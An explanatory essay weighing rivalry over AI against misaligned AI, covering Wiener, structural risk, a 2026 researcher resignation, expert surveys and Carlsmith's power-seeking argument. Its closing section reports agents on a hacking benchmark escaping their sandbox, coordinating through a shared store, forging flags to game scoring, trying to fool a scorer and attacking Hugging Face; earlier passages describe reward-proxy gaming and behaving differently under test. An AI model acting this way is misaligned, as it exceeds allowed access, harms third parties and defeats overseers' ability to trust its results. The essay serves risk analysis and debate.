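# Competition for control of AI and misaligned AI: which is the greater danger?

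## The two fears and where they came from

People who think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about where it would come from. Some fear that an AI much more capable than its makers could pursue aims nobody chose, and that people would be unable to stop it. Others fear the people who own the systems. They say that even if AI follows orders perfectly, states, companies and rulers will cause harm by fighting over who gives the orders. A smaller group of writers worries about a slower process, in which ministries, firms and ordinary people hand decisions to AI one after another until nobody can take them back.

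These fears could all be right, and many people hold more than one, but they call for different laws and different uses of money and attention. A government worried mainly about misaligned AI might welcome a few careful companies controlling the technology, while one worried mainly about concentrated power would object to so few companies having that control.

### A power grid run by AI

Suppose a country puts an AI system in charge of its electricity grid. The system decides which power stations run, trades electricity with neighbouring countries, and chooses which districts lose power when supply runs short. This could go wrong in at least four ways.

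The engineers might train the system by rewarding a low count of recorded blackouts. They want reliable power, but the system learns to pursue the low count, and a village whose meters are off records no blackouts. This is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. With a simple grid controller, somebody would notice the villages without power and fix the fault. People who fear a catastrophe from misalignment are thinking of a system capable enough to foresee the fix and block it, and in particular of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An *AI takeover* would occur if AI systems gained decisive power over humanity against human wishes. Explaining why a system would seek power requires a separate, long argument.

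Now suppose the training went perfectly, and the system always does what its controller wants. Its controller is a president who expects to lose the next election and orders it to cut off the cities that vote for the opposition. It does so, and nothing in the software has malfunctioned. This is *obedient AI*, a system that reliably does what whoever controls it wants, whether or not that is good for others. The harm is *misuse*, which people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they wish. If one person or a small group used AI to gain decisive power over everyone else, that would be a *human takeover*. This case is easy to miss when a system is called "aligned", because people use the word both for a system that does what its controller wants and for a system that does good.

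Or the ministry plans a year of tests, but then a rival country announces that its own AI-run grid is already powering its factories at half the cost. The ministry skips the tests and switches the system on. This is a *race*, a competition in which each side speeds up, and may cut safety work, for fear that another will get there first. The year of tests was part of the *alignment tax*, the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe and obedient. A race makes this look like too great a sacrifice. Races are part of a wider *competition for control*, the rivalry between states, companies or factions over who builds, owns and directs the most capable AI. The untested system that comes out of a race might be misaligned, might obey people who misuse it, or might work fine.

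Finally, the system might work well for twenty years. Its choices are better than the engineers' own, so the engineers stop checking them and later retire. The minister keeps the legal right to overrule the system, but nobody at the ministry can tell whether an override would keep the power on in hospitals or black out the capital. Each choice the system makes is now a *delegated decision*, one that a person or institution has authorised an AI system to make, or in practice accepts from it without checking. Whether the country has consented to this is in question. *Consent* is agreement that authorises another to act, and people usually hold that it binds only if it is informed, free and open to withdrawal. The ministry can no longer withdraw. When this kind of loss spreads across the economy, the state and culture, it is called *gradual disempowerment*.

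Both sides of the real debate also use power grids as an example. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, asked readers to imagine AI agents disrupting a power grid for reasons only the agents understand. Six days earlier, Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, had used a grid to illustrate the other fear, arguing that a country that lets a US firm manage its electricity grid gives the firm's side a weapon to use against it.

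### Wiener's two warnings

Fear of machines is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote about machines conquering mankind in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The argument about whether to fear the machines or their owners began in the late 1940s, around the work of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* ran a review by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who used the book to speculate about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls this idea a dystopia at the birth of computing. Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information on production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and work out what was most likely to happen next. A state with such a machine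 would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everybody else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

Dubarle did not think the machine was close, since human affairs are unstable and the rules change while people play. He thought it might still work if most players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or if they had enough goodwill to refer their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. In the second case, people give up their decisions willingly, for the sake of stability, which is closer to the example of the ministry that forgot how to run its grid than to tyranny.

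Writing around 1950, Wiener feared people more than machines. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried that a person or group might use such machines to increase their control over the rest of humanity, or that leaders might do so without machines, through political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He suspected that planners on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something similar by treating world politics as a game to win.

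Between 1950 and 1960, Wiener's emphasis shifted from the danger posed by people to the danger posed by machines. One reason he gave was that programs had started beating the people who wrote them. But he was already warning in the earlier period that a machine able to learn would not necessarily decide as people would have, and that people could not escape responsibility by handing it to the machine.

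In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He also took little comfort in the fact that people can, in principle, work out what any machine of theirs is doing, because they may work it out too late to act, like a driver who notices a wall when the car can no longer stop.

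In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles, having learned six months late that production should have stopped. In another, a military machine trains on war games because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the scoring is slightly off, the machine may win on points while the nation is destroyed. Wiener advised anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt to make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In both examples, people state the purpose badly and the machine acts too fast for them to correct it, so it can do harm without being hostile.

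Current worries about misalignment go further than this, because developers now train systems whose aims may differ from anything a human wrote down. Wiener came near this harder problem once, in a passage about slavery. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He guessed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up running the affairs of less intelligent Roman masters.

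### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, policy analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risks came from people using AI unethically, and the standard examples were fake videos and drone bombs. Accident risks came from systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. These categories roughly correspond to the fear of people and the fear of machines.

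In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, when someone misuses a technology or it malfunctions. They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural, to cover how technology shapes people's incentives and how those incentives shape technology in turn. Their example was the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring on a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI could have a similar effect if it helped states track one another's nuclear forces. A state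 that feared losing its missiles might strike early in a crisis, and the fighting need not involve any AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example of a structural risk is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They were afraid that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk is whether the danger would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. Better engineers might have helped, but they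 would have faced the same pressure.

In the power grid examples, the system that switches off meters is an accident, the president's order is misuse, and the skipped year of tests is structural. The ministry that can no longer run its own grid is harder to classify. Structural is the closest fit, because one cautious official would not have changed the outcome. But most of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples depend on competition or outside pressure, and an institution can gradually become dependent without either.

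The labels have critics. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, took it to mean that much of the extinction risk may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an "accident" does not absolve anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was the one that suggests nobody in particular did wrong. The dispute is partly about words, but the choice of word also suggests who should answer for the harm. Uber's switched-off brake could fit any of the three categories, depending on whether one looks at the car, the engineers or the market.

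### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and announced it in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It also noted that both companies had announced that summer that some of their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those announcements probably help explain why so many people were ready to listen.

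Coxon was not a senior figure. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he had worked at the two companies for three years in all but had joined Anthropic only that July. His posts carried weight because of how people inside the company responded. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models,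 but Amodei wanted to pace the work without halting it.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and nobody can measure such a probability. Other prominent people still find the figure believable. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable" on British television.

Coxon's complaint contains both fears. He describes a disaster in which nobody can control the machines, and he attributes it to competition. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes and carry on because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Many later commentators dropped this link and asked readers to choose between the two fears.

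Within days of one another, several writers named people, rather than AI itself, as the greater danger. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, saw a much higher risk in humans sending AI on destructive missions than in AI deciding to exterminate anyone. Garzón, who writes from the ecosocialist left, said that humanity was not about to lose control of AI, because a minority had held that control all along. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, argued that the obvious threat is that stupid and evil humans control AI completely, in the middle of an arms race with China. These writers are not political allies. Franzen, a self-described progressive who votes Democrat, agrees with Donald Trump that fears of extinction are overblown, while Johnstone wants an end to capitalism.

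Rhodes recounts that Trump told a conference audience by phone that the robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The public seems to have been less sure. Franzen cites a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September and based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. That figure calls for some caution, because Blue Rose leans Democratic and a Washington think tank had earlier criticised its AI polling for leading questions.

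Some commentators objected to the terms of the debate. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the AI industry had written the extinction story itself and that journalists had barely questioned it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Rhodes also declined to choose between the two fears. He worries about agents that evade their restrictions, and he thinks industry and government now both use the "race" with China as an excuse when someone asks them to stop.

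The argument continued through the autumn. In October Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, granted that AI was causing widespread and multiplying problems but said none of them involved "a digital demon that kills us all". In late November RealClearPolitics' *Regulation, 'Guidance' and AI's Real Threat to Humanity* (2026) pointed readers to a New York Post column in which Glenn Reynolds advised worrying about the people behind the machine.

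## What it means to call one danger the main one

Someone who calls rivalry over AI the main danger, ahead of misaligned AI, may be making any of four claims:

- Harm from rivalry is likelier.
- Harm from rivalry would be worse if it came.
- Rivalry causes the other danger, for instance by pushing companies to release systems they have not tested.
- People can do more about rivalry now, for the same money and effort.

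The same ambiguity arises in medicine. Flu is more likely than a stroke, but a stroke is worse. High blood pressure causes strokes, but the most useful thing to do today may be to give a flu jab. A doctor asked to name the main danger to a patient would first want to know how the answer would be used.

The commentators of September 2026 rarely specified which claim they were making. Franzen's claim was mostly about likelihood, and Coxon's was about causes. Coxon could accept that misuse is more likely and still be right about what competition leads to.

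### Two advisers who agree on the facts

Suppose two advisers to a charitable fund, Ines and Tom, agree that over the next thirty years there is a 15% chance of a human takeover and a 10% chance of an AI takeover. They expect an AI takeover to kill far more people, and they think half the chance of one comes from racing. They also believe that $50 million would cut either the chance of a human takeover by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of an AI takeover by 0.3 percentage points.

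Ines calls human takeover the main danger because it is more likely. Tom says the main danger is AI takeover because it would be worse. A colleague who only wants to decide where to send the money agrees with Tom, but for a different reason, the 0.3 points. More research would not settle this because they don't disagree about any fact.

Ines and Tom could multiply each probability by how bad the outcome would be. AI takeover then comes first if it is more than one and a half times as bad as human takeover (15 divided by 10). But the forecast does not include how much worse one outcome is than the other. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents all future generations might put that ratio in the thousands, while someone who thinks centuries of tyranny are about as bad as death might put it close to one. So they could agree on all the facts and the method and still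 rank the dangers differently because they value different things.

Forecasters who treat timing differently can also seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose the 10% for AI takeover is the chance *if nothing else has gone wrong first*, and that any human takeover would come earlier and prevent an AI one. The overall chance of an AI takeover is then 85% of 10%, or 8.5%. One forecaster might quote 10% and another 8.5% while holding identical views.

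Other disputes are about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation must start with human misuse. Others worried about both misuse and autonomous systems. Whether AI systems can act on aims of their own is partly a question for experiments, and a good answer would change some of these speakers' minds.

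### Twelve points counted twice

The claim about causes creates an arithmetic problem. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if states and companies race and an 8% chance if they don't, and that solving alignment would reduce the chance to zero either way. These numbers are invented, although researchers have modeled how racing lowers safety.

A diplomat calculates that ending the race would remove 12 of the 20 points of risk. An engineer calculates that solving alignment would remove all 20. Both are right, even though the two reductions add up to 32 points.

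The surplus arises because 12 of the 20 points come from catastrophes that need both a race and an unsolved alignment problem. Removing either condition would prevent these catastrophes, so the diplomat and the engineer can each claim all 12 points. The other 8 points come from catastrophes that need only the unsolved alignment problem, so only the engineer can claim them.

No fact about AI determines how the 20 points should be divided between the two causes, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width. Several divisions add up to 20. If the diplomat succeeds first, the race accounts for 12 points and alignment for 8. If the engineer succeeds first, alignment accounts for all 20. Averaging over the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, gives the race 6 points and alignment 14. Scaling down the original claims in proportion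 until they total 20 gives the race 7.5 and alignment 12.5.

A fund deciding where to spend its money needs to know how much risk each option would remove, given what everyone else is likely to do. It does not need the shares for this. Suppose a treaty campaign has a one in four chance of ending the race, and a research programme has a one in ten chance of solving alignment. On average, the campaign alone would remove 3 points of risk and the research alone 2. Together they would remove 4.7, slightly less than the sum, because in some futures both succeed and the treaty removes nothing that the research has not already removed. The campaign looks better here, even though the Shapley value and the proportional split both give alignment the larger share.

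The example also leaves out harms that competition causes without misalignment. Two states with perfectly obedient AI systems can still go to war, and solving alignment would not stop them.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), most real-world risks will combine several causes. People who misuse a system can corrupt its training and leave it misaligned, and commercial or political pressure can make misalignment worse by rushing a release.

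### Two older surveys

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is one of the older and more direct attempts to have experts rank the dangers. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and then to divide 100% among five explanations and a sixth option, "other scenarios".

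Three of the explanations involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system rapidly takes over the world. In another, training accidentally teaches many systems to seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people lose influence over the future. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that developments in AI had made possible or worse.

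The five scenarios were close to a tie. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, which is more than three times 12.5% because medians do not add up the way averages do. The average for each scenario was between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together averaged between 30% and 36%.

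Although the averages were tied, individual respondents disagreed widely. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Most respondents also reported being unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 69% said they now thought the single hostile system less likely than they had when they entered the field.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised readers to treat the survey's results with caution, partly because the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Using the results to compare rivalry with misalignment raises another problem, because the survey classified dangers by the last step in the causal chain, a habit Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to in 2019. The war option covered only catastrophes that people bring about through deliberate acts, such as using nuclear weapons. If two companies raced and one of them released a system that took over the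 world, the catastrophe would count under misalignment.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey in the autumn of 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality.

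None of these five leading worries is about a system pursuing aims of its own. But "concern" can mean that a scenario is likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate these meanings. The ranking therefore does not establish that respondents saw people as the greater danger. Fake videos were already common in 2023, and a respondent could think them certain to spread and still fear them less than a takeover.

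The same survey shows that the importance of a problem can differ from the value of working on it now. After reading a short summary of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

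### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It reports a Delphi study, run between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries and covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies added no new safety measures and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

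| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The bottom three rows matter most for comparing the two dangers, and without new measures their figures are nearly equal. The margins of error are far wider than the gaps between them. The 95% interval for power centralisation, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. With pragmatic measures, competition falls most and power centralisation least. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it.

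Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding that competition is the danger people can do most about. The experts may have thought competition easier to control, they may have assumed that measures were already on the way, or the higher figures may have had more room to fall. The description of the measures was also very brief, so the experts probably imagined different policies. The researchers did not ask which policies would work.

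The study also provides little information about severity, because it sets a low bar for a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in losses or a worldwide slide into permanent authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The rows also overlap, as the diplomat's and the engineer's claims did. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. "Competitive dynamics" covers races that make developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so much of its harm must also fall under other rows. In the written comments, one expert counted suicides linked to chatbots under competition, because companies compete to keep users engaged, while another counted them under loss of human agency, because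 people had come to depend on the systems. MIT Sloan, the business school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relayed the researchers' warning against adding the probabilities into a single figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) helps separate likelihood from severity. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked them to imagine rapid progress that leaves AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would have become authoritarian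 by 2040.

Someone who ranks the dangers by likelihood would worry more about democracies failing, while someone who ranks them by severity would probably worry more about the catastrophe. Neither figure corresponds exactly to one of the two dangers, because the question about mass death did not separate misaligned AI from people using AI to kill, and a democracy can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, without the assumption of rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same, which suggests that the experts thought AI would contribute to democracies failing.

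The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, also surveyed 350 experts. Their top concerns included disrupted labour markets, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, by which they meant AI companies gaining power over the governments supposed to oversee them. These are mostly worries about who holds power, though we might expect such worries from a panel assembled to discuss governance.

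A survey of people who work on extreme risks is perhaps more surprising, because many of them built their careers on the fear of misaligned AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or less into each problem, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more, while misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

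Respondents were asked where the next bit of effort should go, so this result doesn't mean that the group thinks human takeover is more likely or worse. One respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important and that the answers reflected which seemed most neglected. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and the negative score came almost entirely from those who expected it later.

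One critic in the comments thought the question was muddled because some people may have voted for more resources on every problem, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. The critic also complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and promoted memos that argued for work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many respondents had thought about these questions long before the event. Both may be right, but 59 people at an invitation-only meeting cannot represent the whole field.

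### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and another for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would do so. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, and the averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. The medians differed in the same way in 2022.

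This is probably because naming a particular route to disaster makes it easier to picture. If so, a questionnaire that describes rogue AI vividly and rivalry vaguely will make respondents more inclined to fear rogue AI, and vice versa. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

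O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers to put a probability on extinction treats them as prophets and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their survey of 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, at 9.9%. Only 3% named existential risk. One researcher wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but was worried about how people deploy much stupider systems.

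Nearly equal shares of respondents named misalignment and control of AI by a few, with 4.0% naming alignment and control and 3.9% naming the concentration of power. The 3% for existential risk does not contradict the 2023 survey, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A researcher can believe there is a one in ten chance of disaster decades from now and still name fake news when allowed only one worry. The open question is probably biased towards whatever is already in the headlines. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey that asked it, and their answers date from mid-2024.

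Survey results depend on who answers as much as on what they read. In the Delphi study, 125 experts claimed expertise in misalignment and 68 in competition, so comparing the ratings of the two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for such surveys are more worried than their peers, and may be especially worried about their own speciality. The order changed when every expert could choose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI, which specialists had ranked twentieth for severity, came eighth.

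The public can look more or less frightened than experts, depending on the question. Most respondents to Blue Rose's September poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a far smaller danger, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Its public panel put the chance at 35%, while the median expert put it at 62%. The same person could easily have given both of the public's answers, because "somewhat likely" is not a specific probability and "eventually" has no deadline.

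## Danger from systems that act against human interests

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument for fearing misaligned AI in six premises. He gave each premise a probability, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system that plans towards a goal will usually do better with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interrupt it. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary industrial accidents. Fallout from a damaged nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stop the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with the wrong goal might try to stop the people correcting it.

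### Carlsmith's six premises

To estimate how likely a catastrophe is by 2070, Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise of the argument, conditional on the earlier premises being true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

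| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some flawed systems, once in use, seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
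| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A moderate change, such as raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each, is enough to double the product.

People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower the result. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that. But he notes that his estimate could be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and because very specific stories about the future usually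 turn out wrong.

A defense of premise 3 has to explain why anyone would use a system that will turn against them. If house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, nobody would buy the robots. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and airlines cancelled orders worth tens of billions more, so companies have good reasons to keep dangerous products off the market. Carlsmith is more worried about useful systems that behave well in tests.

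A system might pass its tests because they leave out the situations in which its aims would go wrong. It might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test, so they survived and copied themselves outside it. Mutation and selection produced this behaviour without any planning.

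### Which premises need a rival

To show how hard it would be to refuse a useful AI system, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines or military strategies. The chimpanzees do not care about helping humans and would take power if it got them more food. Even people who knew this would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, and a politician who refused their advice might lose a Senate race to an opponent who took it.

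Only the Senate race involves a rival, and competition also plays only a partial role in the six premises. Premises 1 and 6 do not rely on it. Premise 2 rests mainly on the usefulness of planning systems, which would tempt a monopolist too.

Premises 3 and 4 assume competitive pressure. In putting premise 3 at 40%, Carlsmith allows for developers who knowingly release doubtful systems, partly because of what he calls "dysfunctional competitive dynamics". He puts premise 4 at 65% because he expects the least responsible developers to go ahead and others to follow to avoid being left behind. Premise 5 involves competition less directly, since rivals might have to cooperate after a trillion-dollar disaster to prevent a larger one.

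Suppose that without rivalry the probability of premise 3 fell from 40% to 30% and that of premise 4 from 65% to 40%. These figures are invented, but they would lower the total from 5.1% to 2.4%. A little over half of the risk would then depend on competition, and the rest would remain even if only one company were developing AI.

Carlsmith does not think competition must ruin safety. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation and legal liability keep their standards up. Researchers have built formal models of how far a race lowers safety, but premises 3 and 4 require only that some developers give in to competitive pressure.

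### A contest without a winner

Some people who fear misalignment also think that companies and states are fighting over something nobody can own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a system that was autonomous, general and more capable than people would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". In his view, each competitor believes intelligence brings power and trusts itself most to use that power well, but none would gain power from such a system. He argued that AI itself will win the race if it goes on for much longer.

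If so, alignment comes first, because a country gains nothing by winning a race to build a superintelligence it cannot control. Debating who should direct such a system is of little use while nobody knows how to make it follow instructions.

This reasoning applies to systems that nobody can control, but not to dangerous systems that obey their operators. An AI that can break into a rival's electricity grid, and stops when told to, is well worth fighting over because it can give its operator an advantage. The people who rely on that grid can lose a great deal. Such systems need not be superintelligent, so they will probably arrive before the ones Aguirre has in mind, and rivalry over them could cause harm sooner.

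States could also go to war over a system that nobody could have controlled, because they would not know this in advance. Aguirre warns that major powers will act if they think an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage. The risk of war depends on what governments believe about the system, and they may believe that its builder will control it.

It is also unclear how often people could control such AI. Aguirre argues that superhuman general AI is inherently uncontrollable because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. But control comes in degrees. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that societies limit crime partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and that nobody expects either method to make a person safe with unlimited power. Nobody knows whether a similar mixture would restrain a superintelligence,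 but it might restrain a weaker system for long enough to give its owner a real advantage.

Aguirre accepts that many of the dangers would remain even if someone solved alignment, such as the possibility that a few giant companies could absorb much of the economy. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI, and developers to build tools that lack at least one of full autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His argument is better read as a case against building superintelligence at all than for worrying about misalignment now and rivalry later.

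### The break-in at Hugging Face

Carlsmith expected weaker systems to give "warning shots" before any catastrophe. His examples included breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating rewards. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test, entered another company's systems and tried to rig their own scores.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The set includes 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly, and some tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store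 and posted a request for help.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Two work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

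The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

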